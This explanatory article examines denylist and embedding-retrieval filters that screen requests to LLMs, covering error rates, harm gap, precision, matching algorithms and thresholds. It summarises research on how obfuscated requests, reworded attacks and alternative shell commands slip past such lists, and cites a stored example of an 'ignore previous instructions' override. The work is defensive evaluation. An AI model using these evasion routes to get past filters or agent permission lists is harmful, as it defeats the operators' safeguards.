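# Denylists and retrieval-based blocklists as filters for harmful LLM requests, and why they fail under obfuscation

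## What a request filter does and how its errors are counted

A guardrail is software, separate from a large language model (LLM), that reads the model's inputs or outputs and allows or blocks them. Companies that run chatbots add guardrails because safety training does not make a model decline every harmful request. Two of the simplest guardrails work from a list. A denylist holds words, phrases or patterns and blocks any request that contains one of them. A retrieval blocklist holds examples of harmful requests and blocks any new request that is close to one of them. To measure closeness, a program converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

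Both filters need little computation and are easy to understand, but both are vulnerable to obfuscation. A user can change the form of a request, such as its spelling or alphabet, so that the filter no longer detects it but the model can still interpret it. Evaluating a filter requires counting both the harmful requests it lets through and the harmless ones it blocks.

### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks a guarded chatbot how to get a wine stain out of a shirt. The filter checks the question first and either allows or blocks it. If the filter allows the question, it passes the text unchanged to the target model (the model that the filter protects), which writes the answer. If the filter blocks the question, the target model never receives it and the user sees a stock refusal. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks (requests written to get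 around a model's safety training), gives the example "Sorry, I cannot assist with that". Guardrails that check the model's answer are slower because they have to wait for the model to finish writing. A request filter can stop a request before the model uses any computation on it.

A harmful request succeeds only if the filter lets it through and the target model then complies, so a low success rate may reflect the model's refusals rather than the filter's. Wang and colleagues put a perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, in front of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Averaged over nine kinds of attack, the filter let 95.8% of the jailbreaks through, yet only 23.9% of them succeeded. The success rate for the same model with no guardrail was 23.7%.

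Filter blocks are easy to separate from model refusals because the filter's stock sentence replaces the model's answer, so no single request can produce both. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted blocks by exact match on that sentence. They placed WildGuard, a language model trained for moderation, in front of two open models and sent 100 encoded harmful requests per test. WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of them, and the target models refused another 34 to 44 on their own. WildGuard therefore produced only 41 to 45% of the refusals, but a results table that combined the two sources would have credited it with all of them.

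### Rules, classifiers and LLM judges

Wang and colleagues sort guardrails by technique into rule-based, model-based and LLM-based. A rule-based guardrail looks for keywords or regular expressions (regexes), which are patterns that match many strings, such as anything shaped like a phone number. It runs fast and it is easy to see why it flagged a request, but it misses attacks that fit no rule. A model-based guardrail computes a statistic or applies a trained classifier, such as Meta's small classifier Prompt Guard. It handles more varied attacks but needs training data. An LLM-based guardrail uses a second language model to judge the request, sometimes after reasoning step by step, as GuardReasoner does. GuardReasoner reduced the average attack success rate from 23.7% to 13.5% when it checked requests before they reached the target model. This was the best result among the thirteen configurations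 that Wang and colleagues tested, but GuardReasoner was also among the slowest and most memory-intensive.

The denylist is rule-based, but the retrieval blocklist is harder to classify. Wang and colleagues classify a nearest-neighbour method as model-based, and the embedding does come from a trained model, but the filter's operator need not train anything. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) describes a filter that stores 13,811 English jailbreak prompts and blocks any request close enough to one of them. It uses an existing embedding model without fine-tuning, and only the blocking threshold is fitted to data. In daily use, it is a list with looser matching. Such embedding blocklists are "ubiquitous", according to *LLMail-Inject* (2025), which documents a public contest in prompt injection (hiding instructions to a model in text that it processes).

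### Why papers use the lists as baselines

A baseline is the simple method that a new one has to beat. Lists suit this role partly because they meet the practical demands on a first filter, which runs on every request. Corll (2026) concludes in *The Mirror Design Pattern* that such a filter should be fast, deterministic, open to inspection and immune to instructions in the text it screens. A denylist meets all four conditions, but an LLM judge is weak on the last because a request can contain instructions addressed to the judge.

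Lists are also quick to change. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) notes that one advantage of a similarity store is that operators can keep adding new attack patterns without retraining a model. An operator who spots a new attack can block it within minutes, and can remove the entry just as quickly if it blocks ordinary users.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this speed helps. An LLM wrote regexes to block six jailbreak strategies, using observed attacks and LLM-generated variants. After one observed example of each strategy, the regexes cut the attack success rate more than fifteenfold. They lost much of that advantage on unseen variants of the same strategies, where a fine-tuned classifier held up better.

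Even so, a few rules can be difficult to outperform. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, planted instructions to AI reviewers in legal contracts and tested eleven trained guards and five regexes on them. The regexes wrongly flagged 0.29% of 683 clean commercial contracts and caught 22.2% of the planted instructions, or two of the nine templates. No trained guard did better than the regexes on one of these measures without doing worse on the other, and two guards flagged more than 90% of the clean contracts. The regexes' catch rate is low, and even that may be inflated because the same team appears to have written both the rules and the planted text. Corll similarly reports that 99.2% of the blocks made by 75 hand-written regexes were correct, but that they caught only 14.1% of the attacks.

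### Blocks, misses and the harm gap

A filter's verdict on a request has four possible outcomes. Blocking a harmful request is a true positive, and allowing one is a false negative, or miss. Blocking a benign request is a false positive, and allowing one is a true negative. The block rate is the share of requests in a set that the filter blocks. For harmful requests, this is the true positive rate, which many papers call recall. For benign requests, it is the false positive rate.

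Corll's main experiment gives a worked case. The test set held 248 malicious and 276 benign texts, and the filter was a small trained classifier that looks at short runs of characters. It blocked 238 of the malicious texts and missed 10, a block rate of 96.0%. It also blocked 31 of the benign ones, a false positive rate of 11.2%. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives the harm gap:

harm gap = block rate on harmful requests − block rate on benign requests

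The gap here is about 0.85. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the name for this gap in refusals by models. On requests written in plain English, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful ones and 10% of benign ones on the same themes, a gap of 0.82. The same calculation works for a filter. Statisticians call it Youden's J, after W. J. Youden, who proposed it in 1950 for medical tests. It ranges from −1 to 1. At 1 the filter makes no errors, at 0 its decisions give no information about whether a request is harmful, and below 0 it blocks a larger share of benign requests than of harmful ones.

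The choice of benign requests strongly affects the results. In the study that separated guard blocks from model refusals, Zhang and colleagues also tested two guards on plainly written text. With ordinary benign requests, WildGuard had a gap of 87 points and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, had a gap of 80. With benign requests chosen to be difficult, WildGuard's gap fell to 22 points and Llama Guard 3's to 71, which reversed their order. A test of whether a filter recognises harm, rather than a subject or vocabulary, therefore needs matched benign requests, which are harmless but cover the same subjects as the harmful ones.

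### The ROC square

A filter's two block rates determine its point on a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) plot. The horizontal axis shows the false positive rate and the vertical axis shows the true positive rate, both from 0 to 1. A perfect filter is at the top left corner, where it blocks every harmful request and no benign ones.

The two rates are equal on the diagonal from bottom left to top right, so the harm gap there is zero. A point's harm gap is its height above this diagonal. A filter that blocks 30% of requests at random is on the diagonal, at 0.3 on both axes. A filter that allows everything is at the bottom left, and one that blocks everything is at the top right, even though it would get a perfect score on a test with only harmful requests. A filter that works on plain text can end up on the diagonal when the requests are disguised.

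Many filters have an adjustable threshold, so they can move within the square. A retrieval blocklist, for example, computes a similarity score and blocks a request when the score reaches the threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful and benign requests, which moves the filter up and to the right. Plotting the filter at every threshold gives a curve between the two ends of the diagonal. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of guardrail classifiers, picks one point on the curve by maximising Youden's J. It also uses a "pessimistic" threshold, set at the lowest score of any known harmful example, which catches every known example regardless of how many benign requests it blocks. An ordinary denylist, such as the five regexes of Heimann and colleagues, has no threshold because a string either matches or doesn't. It is therefore a single point in the square, which moves only when someone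 edits the list.

Measured filters fall in quite different parts of the square. *StepShield* (2026) tested monitors for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools, including StaticGuard, which matches patterns. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) ran Llama Guard 3 on two sets of violations. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guardrail models, one of which, PolyGuard-8B, had fairly low rates of both kinds of error on prompts. The test sets differ, so the table shows what error rates filters can have but does not rank the filters.

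| Filter and test | Harmful blocked | Benign blocked | Harm gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character-based classifier, prompt injections | 96.0% | 11.2% | 0.85 | Corll |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M), same test set | 44.4% | 5.1% | 0.39 | Corll |
| PolyGuard-8B, prompts | 90.4% | 9.1% | 0.81 | *TRACE* |
| Llama Guard 3, curated violations | 85% | 9% | 0.76 | *What Can Be Enforced?* |
| Llama Guard 3, injections against agents | 54% | 10% | 0.44 | *What Can Be Enforced?* |
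| StaticGuard, agent behaviour | 86% | 78% | 0.08 | *StepShield* |

StaticGuard blocks slightly more of the curated violations than Llama Guard 3, but it blocks benign requests at nearly the same rate as those violations. Without the column for benign blocks, it would look like the slightly better filter.

### When harmful requests are rare

A large harm gap does not guarantee that most blocks are correct, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of incoming requests that are harmful. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and a filter blocks 90% of the harmful requests and 5% of the benign ones. Its harm gap is 0.85, as good as the best in the table above.

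| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| All requests | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,085 requests the filter blocks, 90 are harmful, which is under 2%. It blocks about 55 harmless requests for each harmful one.

The share of blocks that are correct is the filter's precision. For a base rate π it follows from the two block rates:

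precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The ROC square cannot show this, because π appears on neither axis. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give a measured example. They studied detectors that read the records of an agent's tool use, but the arithmetic is the same as for a request filter. One detector had an area under its ROC curve of 0.879, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With attacks in 2% of sessions and the threshold fixed on training data, its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one.

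The problem is hard to see in test sets because harmful examples usually make up a large part of them. Nearly half the texts in Corll's set were malicious, and the classifier's precision on that set was 88.5%. Precision would fall below 1% if the error rates stayed the same but only one request in a thousand were harmful.

Whether one in a thousand is the right figure depends on what counts as harmful. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) puts malicious queries at roughly 8% of real traffic, and at that rate about 61% of the requests blocked by the filter in the example would be malicious. *ShareChat* (2025) found toxic user content in 6.8% to 9.7% of chatbot conversations, depending on the detection method, but its measure of toxicity includes rudeness and insults. Requests for seriously dangerous help are presumably much rarer, so for an operator who wants to stop only those, the result would be closer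 to the first calculation.

If one request in a thousand is harmful, a filter that catches 90% of harmful requests needs a false positive rate of about 0.09% or lower for at least half of its blocks to be correct. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's production system, which refused 0.05% of live traffic in a month-long trial. The system's first stage flagged about 5.5% of that traffic, slightly more than the share blocked by the filter in the example, and sent the flagged requests to a second classifier.

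## How a static denylist matches requests

A denylist filter compares the characters in a request with those in each entry on the list. It converts the request to a single letter case, then searches it for each entry in turn. It blocks the request at the first match, or passes it to the target model if nothing matches.

Even without obfuscation, a denylist blocks harmless requests that contain a listed word and misses harmful requests that contain none. Adding entries reduces the misses but tends to increase the false blocks.

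### Matching rules in two products

The details vary between products. PromptGate's *Keyword Blocklist* documentation describes a filter that joins the content of all messages in a request and ignores case, so "Secret" also matches "SeCrEt". The filter stops at the first match and returns an error. Searching for 100 words takes about 10 microseconds on typical input.

*Configure Keyword Guardrails* describes a similar filter in AISIX, a gateway that passes requests from applications to model providers. Each entry is either a literal string, which matches regardless of capitalization, or a regular expression. AISIX searches structured content one segment at a time, so a phrase that starts in one message and ends in the next does not match. A match blocks the request by default, but operators can choose a monitor mode that only records matches, which lets them check what a new entry would block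 before it affects users. If AISIX cannot read a request, for example because its bytes are not valid text, it rejects the request unless the operator has turned on the `fail_open` setting.

Some failures come from configuration. PromptGate lets operators set lists at three levels, and a list at a lower level replaces the one above it. A project that adds a competitor's name to its own list therefore loses the company-wide entries unless it repeats them. In AISIX, a filter inspects nothing until the operator attaches it to traffic, and an invalid regular expression prevents the filter from running.

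PromptGate's error message includes the matching word, which helps with debugging but also lets a user discover denylist entries by trial and error. The AISIX message includes only the guardrail's name.

### Substrings, whole words and regular expressions

Suppose a recipe chatbot has to block questions about tarts. The operator could enter "tart" as a substring, as a whole word or as part of a regular expression:

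| Request | Substring `tart` | Whole word `\btart\b` | Regular expression `\btarts?\b` |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I make a lemon tart? | Block | Block | Block |
| How long do jam tarts keep? | Block | Allow | Block |
| How do I start a sourdough? | Block | Allow | Allow |

A substring matches anywhere, including inside "start". In the other two patterns, `\b` marks a word boundary, where a letter, digit or underscore meets something else, such as a space. The whole-word pattern doesn't match "start", but it misses the plural. The expression in the last column adds an optional "s" and handles all three requests correctly, but it would still miss "tartlet".

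PromptGate matches substrings and provides a separate filter that accepts regular expressions for operators who want to match whole words. Short substrings are risky because they occur inside many other words. In the best-known case, in 1996, AOL's profanity filter stopped residents of Scunthorpe, England, from opening accounts.

An operator who wants to stop employees from pasting access keys into a chatbot can write one regular expression that matches the keys' fixed prefix and length, without knowing any particular key. But someone has to anticipate each variation, and a small mistake in a pattern can make it match far too much or nothing.

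### Checking thousands of entries in one pass

PromptGate searches the text separately for each word on its list, so longer lists take longer to check. If the time grows in proportion to the list's length, checking 10,000 words would take about a millisecond, which is still short compared with the time a language model needs to answer. The delay becomes more noticeable when lists are very long or requests contain whole documents.

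The Aho–Corasick algorithm, which Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick published in 1975, searches for all the entries at once. It first arranges them in a tree, where each path from the root spells the beginning of at least one entry. Entries that start with the same letters share the path for those letters. The algorithm then gives each point in the tree a fallback link, which leads to the longest ending of the string spelled so far that also begins an entry.

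Take a list with the entries "star", "tart" and "art", and the text "start":

| Letter read | Position in the tree | Entries found |
|---|---|---|
| s | s | none |
| t | st | none |
| a | sta | none |
| r | star | star |
| t | tart | tart, art |

At the last letter, no entry begins with "start", so the program follows a fallback link from "star" to "tar", the beginning of "tart". The final "t" completes "tart", and the program also reports "art", which ends at the same letter. It has found all three entries after reading each letter once, although a denylist that blocks on the first hit would have stopped at "star".

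Building the tree takes time roughly proportional to the total length of the entries, but the program only does this when the list changes. Each search takes time proportional to the length of the text plus the number of matches. A list of 10,000 entries therefore needs about as many steps per request as a list of ten, although the larger tree uses more memory. The verdicts are the same as when searching for each entry separately. For whole-word matching, the program also checks the characters on either side of each match.

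### Where the entries come from

Operators can write many entries from their own knowledge. PromptGate suggests internal codenames, competitors' names, sanctioned countries and controlled substances, and recommends an existing curated list for profanity. Others are based on observed attacks, as were the regexes that an LLM wrote in the experiment by Peng and colleagues.

Entries can also come from statistics. Muhaimin and Mastorakis (2025), in *Helping Large Language Models Protect Themselves*, started with a dataset of 14,500 harmful prompts. They removed common words such as "the" and "house", then scored the remaining words by TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). This score rises with how often a word occurs in a text and falls with the number of texts that contain it. Finally, they selected the words with the highest mutual information:

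I(W; Y) = Σ p(w, y) log [p(w, y) / (p(w) p(y))]

W indicates whether a prompt contains the word, Y indicates whether the prompt is harmful, and the sum covers all four combinations. The result is zero if the word is equally common in harmful and safe prompts, and it grows as the word better predicts whether a prompt is harmful.

This process produced 550 words, including "bomb", "revenge" and "shooting". These words indicate a subject, but they also appear in harmless requests, such as questions about shooting a film or the plot of a revenge tragedy. Muhaimin and Mastorakis use a match only to flag a prompt for further analysis, which includes a trained classifier, partly because blocking every match could block well-meaning users.

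A denylist is more dependable when the string itself is the problem. A leaked password or an unreleased product's codename has almost no innocent use outside the company, so a match is nearly always correct. *Configure Keyword Guardrails* uses a similar string as its example entry, a made-up token, and recommends it because ordinary text will not contain it. A denylist is also more dependable against a jailbreak prompt that users copy word for word from a website. An entry with a distinctive sentence from the prompt blocks the copies while developers work on a fix that also covers rewritten versions.

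PromptGate advises against using its list for broad subjects such as politics, which are hard to reduce to a set of words.

### Words without their context

A programmer who asks how to kill a process wants to stop a running program. A denylist with the entry "kill" blocks the question because it matches the word without checking the words around it. An operator can add an exception for "kill a process", but "kill the server" and "kill the lights" would each need their own.

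XSTest, a test suite that Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, measures this kind of error. It contains 250 safe prompts, many of which use words that usually signal danger, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. A filter that relies on such words will block many of the safe prompts.

Newer guardrails can do well on XSTest. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a model called ARBITER to write the best case for both a harmless and a harmful reading of a prompt, then choose between them. It wrongly flagged 12 of the 250 safe prompts (4.80%) and caught 97% of the unsafe ones, which gives a harm gap of 0.92.

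The false positive rate is not low on every test set. The same version of ARBITER wrongly flagged 38.45% of the safe prompts in AEGIS 2.0, another moderation benchmark. ARBITER is also slow for a first filter. Islam and colleagues measured 0.664 seconds per prompt on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor. PromptGate's time for 100 words is more than 60,000 times shorter.

Published measurements of plain keyword filters on recent request benchmarks are scarce. In *Sentra-Guard*, Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues (2025) tested one such filter as a baseline for their detection system. It had an accuracy of 75.02%, a precision of 69.13% and a recall of 81.84%. They describe its false positives only as "Very High", but the other three figures imply that, out of every 1,000 prompts, about 457 were harmful and 543 benign, and that the filter blocked about 374 of the harmful prompts and 167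 of the benign ones. Its false positive rate was therefore about 31%, and its harm gap was 0.51.

These figures call for caution. Hasan and colleagues describe the filter only as predefined patterns and rules, so the result may depend heavily on which words they chose. They report that it takes 63 milliseconds on average, which is thousands of times PromptGate's figure and longer than the 47 milliseconds their own system takes, even though that system runs several neural networks. The size of the test set is also unclear. They say they reserved 15% of a dataset called HarmBench-28K for testing but report results on 24,145 harmful test prompts, which would be most of a dataset of 28,000.

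By contrast, the regexes of Corll and of Heimann and colleagues missed most attacks but rarely blocked anything harmless. Those regexes were narrow and written for particular attacks, whereas a filter that catches 82% of harmful prompts and blocks 31% of benign ones probably contains many common words. The test sets differ, but the results are what one would expect from how the lists work.

A denylist blocks a request if any entry matches, so a new entry can never unblock anything. Each addition leaves both block rates the same or raises them:

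change in harm gap = extra share of harmful requests blocked − extra share of benign requests blocked

By this measure, an entry is worth adding only if the first share is larger than the second. A distinctive sentence from a known jailbreak easily passes because it adds almost nothing to the second share. A common word such as "kill" may fail, especially if many of the service's users are programmers. Requests that existing entries already block count towards neither share, so the value of a new entry also depends on the rest of the list.

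### One aim, many wordings

The opposite error is harder to measure in chat, because nobody can list every way to ask for something. It is easier to measure with computer commands, because a researcher can run a command and check what it did. Chen and Lin (2026) used this method in *One Goal, Many Commands* to study the denylists of AI agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a user's computer.

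Such agents typically use a denylist to block commands outright and an allowlist to let commands run without asking. Everything else goes to the user or to an LLM judge for approval. Chen and Lin cite an Anthropic figure that users approve 93% of the requests they receive. Because users reject so few, stopping dangerous commands depends heavily on the denylist.

Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists with 13,332 rules for the agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode from public GitHub projects. They studied seven file operations, such as reading, deleting and copying. If a list blocked any command that performs an operation, they assumed that its author wanted to stop that operation. They then looked for other commands on the same system that had the same effect but that the list allowed.

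An LLM read the documentation of each command and suggested ways to use it for one of the seven operations. A program ran each suggestion in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and checked the effect. To test whether a command could read a file, for example, the program put a unique marker in a file and checked whether the marker appeared in the output. If a suggestion failed, the LLM received the error message and had up to five attempts to correct the suggestion. The study counted only ways around a list that had worked in these tests.

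For each operation, Chen and Lin calculated the share of incomplete lists:

incompletely blocked rate = lists that miss at least one way to perform the operation / lists that block at least one way

Across the seven operations, this rate ranged from 69.0% to 98.6%. When Chen and Lin grouped projects by popularity, it was at least 44.4% for every operation in every group, although the most popular group contained only 11 lists. The problem also affected a professionally maintained list, the one built into Claude Code. That list is used to flag commands that can run arbitrary code and send them to an LLM judge, but it omitted a standard utility with that ability. Chen and Lin reported the omission to Anthropic.

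They also tested three explanations for the gaps:

- **Unfamiliar commands.** Less widely installed commands were more likely to get around a list, which suggests that authors did not know about them or did not think of them.
- **Commands with several uses.** Commands that could perform more than one of the operations got around a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that could perform only one. Authors may leave such commands off because people need them for ordinary work.
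- **Hidden abilities.** The evidence went against this explanation. Among commands whose short help pages mention the operation, 40.1% could get around a list. Among the rest, the figure was 5.7%. Most of the missing commands were therefore documented in places where authors could have found them.

To be complete, a list meant to stop file reading needed 217 more commands on average, while one meant to stop changes to file permissions needed only three. Many of the extra commands also have legitimate uses, so blocking them would stop the agent from doing some of its normal work.

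Chen and Lin call the rates a lower bound, because the LLM surely did not think of every possibility. But the rates could also be too high, because the study infers each list author's aim from the list itself. Someone who blocks one deletion command may only want to prevent a common accident with that command, and the study would still count the list as incomplete if another command can delete files.

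The problem is probably worse for chat requests. The test system had a limited number of commands, so a denylist author could in principle check them all, but there is no limit to the ways a request can be phrased in English. Even a user who isn't trying to disguise a request may use a synonym, describe a thing without naming it, or spread the question over several sentences. This is an inference from how language works, and the percentages for commands do not give a miss rate for chat denylists.

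### Listing intents instead of strings

One possible remedy is to list meanings instead of strings. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at Uber tested this idea in a guardrail for customer-service agents and similar systems. The guardrail's "blocklist" describes the kinds of request an agent should refuse, and a language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads these descriptions and decides whether a message fits one. The allowlist works the same way but describes what the agent is supposed to do.

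They compared several versions on 2,000 messages to and from four imaginary agents: an office assistant, a Slack assistant, a banking assistant and a travel assistant. Of these, 1,004 were acceptable and 996 were unwanted. The unwanted ones were either attacks or requests outside the agent's job, such as a flight booking sent to the banking assistant.

| Information given to the model | Unwanted messages blocked (of 996) | Acceptable messages blocked (of 1,004) | Difference in block rates |
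|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 747 | 37 | 0.71 |
| Blocklist only | 508 | 87 | 0.42 |
| Refined allowlist only | 949 | 36 | 0.92 |
| Allowlist and blocklist | 976 | 82 | 0.90 |

The blocklist alone did worse than a general description on both counts, catching 87.2% of the attacks but only 14.5% of the requests outside the agent's job, because its entries mostly described attacks. Adding the blocklist to the refined allowlist caught 27 more unwanted messages but blocked 46 more acceptable ones. Pal and colleagues conclude that this addition was not useful, although an operator who considers a missed attack much worse than a false block might prefer to use both lists.

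The test favours the allowlist. Pal and colleagues based the labels on the same allowlist that they gave to the model, so "unwanted" largely meant "not on the allowlist". They also refined the allowlist after studying the model's errors. To check whether this had inflated the result, they repeated the process with separate portions of the data, and the refined version was still about 96% accurate on messages not used in the refinement. This rules out simple overfitting, but it doesn't remove the advantage of basing the labels on the allowlist.

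The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how well a string denylist would do on the same messages, but it shows that even a model that interprets meaning can miss most of what its list leaves out. An allowlist avoids this problem for an agent with a narrow job, such as booking travel. It is much less practical for a general chatbot, because the operator would have to describe nearly everything that people might reasonably ask.

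## How a retrieval blocklist matches requests

A retrieval blocklist usually compares embeddings instead of characters, so even a short list can catch many rewordings, including some that share no words with any entry. But it is harder to adjust than a denylist because every request is similar to every entry to some degree, and a harmless question can be closer to an entry than a reworded attack is.

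### From a request to a verdict

The stored examples can come from public jailbreak collections, research datasets and red-team exercises, in which testers attack a system on its owner's behalf. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* lists all three as sources for the kind of store it tested. An embedding model then turns each example into a fixed number of values. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small produces 1,536 values for a text of any length up to its limit. The filter must use the same model for stored examples and new requests because values from different models are not comparable. An operator who changes models must therefore convert the whole store again.

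Most of these filters measure closeness by cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the dot product, found by multiplying the values in matching positions and adding up the results. ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared values. The similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

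Suppose embeddings had only two values, with a request at (0.8, 0.6) and a stored entry at (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. Both embeddings have length 1, so their similarity is also 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. A second entry at (−0.6, 0.8) would have a similarity of 0 to the same request. A filter with a threshold of 0.65 would still block the request, because one close entry is enough.

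Some systems use straight-line distance instead. When all embeddings have length 1, both methods rank the entries in the same order.

If the store is small, the filter can simply compare the request with every entry. The codebook filter mentioned earlier holds 13,811 prompts with 1,536 values each, so a full comparison takes about 21 million multiplications, which an ordinary processor can finish in milliseconds. Larger stores often use an index that searches only part of the collection and occasionally misses the nearest entry. Producing the request's embedding usually takes longer than the search, especially if the filter calls an outside service to do it.

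Some stores also contain harmless requests, and the filter takes a vote among the k nearest entries. Suppose the nearest entry is a jailbreak with a similarity of 0.82, and the next two are harmless requests at 0.80 and 0.79. A filter that stores only harmful examples and has a threshold of 0.65 blocks the request. A vote with k = 1 also blocks it, but a vote with k = 3 allows it by two to one.

### Shared words and shared meaning

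Retrieval does not require embeddings. Search engines have long ranked documents with BM25, a formula that Stephen Robertson and colleagues developed in the 1990s, and a filter can use it to compare a request with stored examples. BM25 is a relative of TF-IDF. It adds up a score for each word w in the request:

BM25 = Σ IDF(w) × f (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ (1 − b + b L / L̄))

IDF(w) is larger for words that occur in few entries. f is how many times w occurs in the entry, L is the entry's length, and L̄ is the average entry length. The constants k₁ and b, often set to about 1.2 and 0.75, limit the effect of repeated words and of long entries.

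A word in the request adds to the score only if it also occurs in the entry. If the recipe chatbot's store contains "How do I make a lemon tart?", the question "What are the steps for a pastry case filled with citrus curd?" scores almost nothing, because the two share only the word "a". An embedding model would probably place the two questions fairly close together.

The AISIX gateway, whose keyword filter the previous section described, also has an embedding filter. *Semantic Screening Guardrails* describes a test of this filter in which a stored example tells the model to ignore its previous instructions. The test request means the same thing but shares only the word "and" with the stored example. With the example settings, the filter blocks the request.

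Word-based retrieval takes little compute, and an operator can see exactly which words produced a score. It is also likely to do better than embeddings with an unusual string that was absent from the embedding model's training data, such as an unreleased product's codename. But BM25 scores have no upper limit and tend to grow with the length of the request, so one threshold may not suit both short and long requests. *Semantic Screening Guardrails* recommends keyword rules for exact matching that takes little compute, and embeddings for policies that must cover varied wording.

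### Choosing a threshold

Recommended starting thresholds differ between products. WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guard* documents a filter that compares requests with lists of denied and allowed phrases. The default similarity threshold for both lists is 0.65, which WSO2 describes as a starting point. Raising the threshold means fewer requests match either list, so the filter blocks fewer requests when checking the denied list and more when checking the allowed list.

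AISIX has no default threshold because similarity scores vary between embedding models. Its example uses text-embedding-3-small with a threshold of 0.47, chosen only because it separates the reworded instruction from a question about the weather in Shanghai. WSO2's sample configuration uses the same model. A request that scored 0.55 would pass WSO2's filter at the default setting, but the AISIX example would block it.

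The deeper problem is that embedding models are not built to recognise harm. *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (Galinkin and Sablotny, 2025) explains that developers may train a model to place similar texts close together or questions near their answers. Both goals make subject matter important, but neither requires the model to separate a harmful question from a harmless one on the same subject.

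Suppose the recipe chatbot's operator wants to block instructions for making tarts but allow questions about buying them. The stored entry is still "How do I make a lemon tart?" The question about a pastry case with citrus curd might have a similarity of 0.60 to that entry, and "Where can I buy a lemon tart?" might have a similarity of 0.75. A threshold of 0.60 or lower blocks both questions, and one above 0.75 allows both. A threshold in between blocks only the question the operator wanted to allow.

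Similar errors occur in practice. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes two harmless requests that its filter matched to stored jailbreaks. A request for a one-day itinerary in Rome matched a prompt for planning an adventure trip, and a request for a debugging exercise for interns matched a prompt that casts the model as a coding mentor. Chang and colleagues attribute these errors to cautious matching against old jailbreak prompts. But the published excerpts of the stored prompts look harmless too. They came from a public jailbreak collection, and the system fills its store automatically from popular datasets, without anyone checking the entries. Some of the over-blocking may therefore come from mislabelled entries. If so, the remedy is to delete them, because raising the threshold would also make the valid entries match fewer requests.

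The amount of text in each comparison also affects matching. One embedding has to represent all of the text, so a short violation in a long conversation may have little effect on it. AISIX avoids this by scoring each message separately, starting with the newest, but by default it screens at most eight messages. WSO2's filter compares the entire payload unless the operator specifies which part to compare. Some embedding models also accept at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a filter that uses one must cut or split longer text.

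*Semantic Screening Guardrails* advises operators to calibrate a threshold by scoring representative requests, then studying the scores of real traffic in monitor mode. The sample should include every language that users write in, because similarity across languages depends on the model. For an allowlist, it should also include short messages such as "ok, thanks", which resemble no approved topic. This helps operators find a gap between the scores of wanted and unwanted requests, if there is one.

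Like PromptGate's error message, WSO2's response to a blocked request can reveal what matched. It can include the phrase and its similarity score, but this option is off by default.

### A separate threshold for each entry

The *LLMail-Inject* contest organisers saw two problems with using a single threshold. An operator must measure errors on a separate set of data to choose it, and one value may not suit all entries, because rewordings stay closer to the original for some sentences than for others. Their alternative, the conformal blocklist, gives each entry its own threshold. It is named after conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to set limits with a known failure rate.

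For each entry, a language model writes k paraphrases, and the program measures the distance from each paraphrase to the entry. The distance can be 1 minus the cosine similarity, so smaller values mean closer texts. The operator also chooses a miss rate α. After sorting the distances from smallest to largest, the program takes the one in this position as the threshold:

position = ⌈(1 − α)(k + 1)⌉

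The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For 19 paraphrases and a miss rate of 10%, the position is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest distance. The filter blocks a new text if its distance from any entry is no greater than that entry's threshold. (The paper prints this last inequality the wrong way round, but its definition of an ordinary blocklist makes the intended direction clear.)

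Suppose the 18th smallest distance is 0.15 for one entry and 0.40 for another. A new text at a distance of 0.25 from both would match only the second entry. A single threshold of 0.25 for both entries would be too loose for the first and miss many paraphrases of the second.

The guarantee follows from ranking the distances. If the same language model writes one more paraphrase of the entry, there are 20 distances, and the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which happens 10% of the time. This rate is an average over possible sets of paraphrases, so the miss rate for one particular set may be higher.

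The argument assumes that the new text is drawn in the same way as the 19 paraphrases. If a person or another model writes it, its distance may not be equally likely to fall at each rank among theirs. A text disguised to get past the filter clearly breaks this assumption. The contest's organisers state that the guarantee does not cover attackers who adapt to the filter or generate their attacks differently. The guarantee also covers only misses, so if an entry's paraphrases are widely scattered, its threshold is loose and the method does not limit how many harmless texts fall within it.

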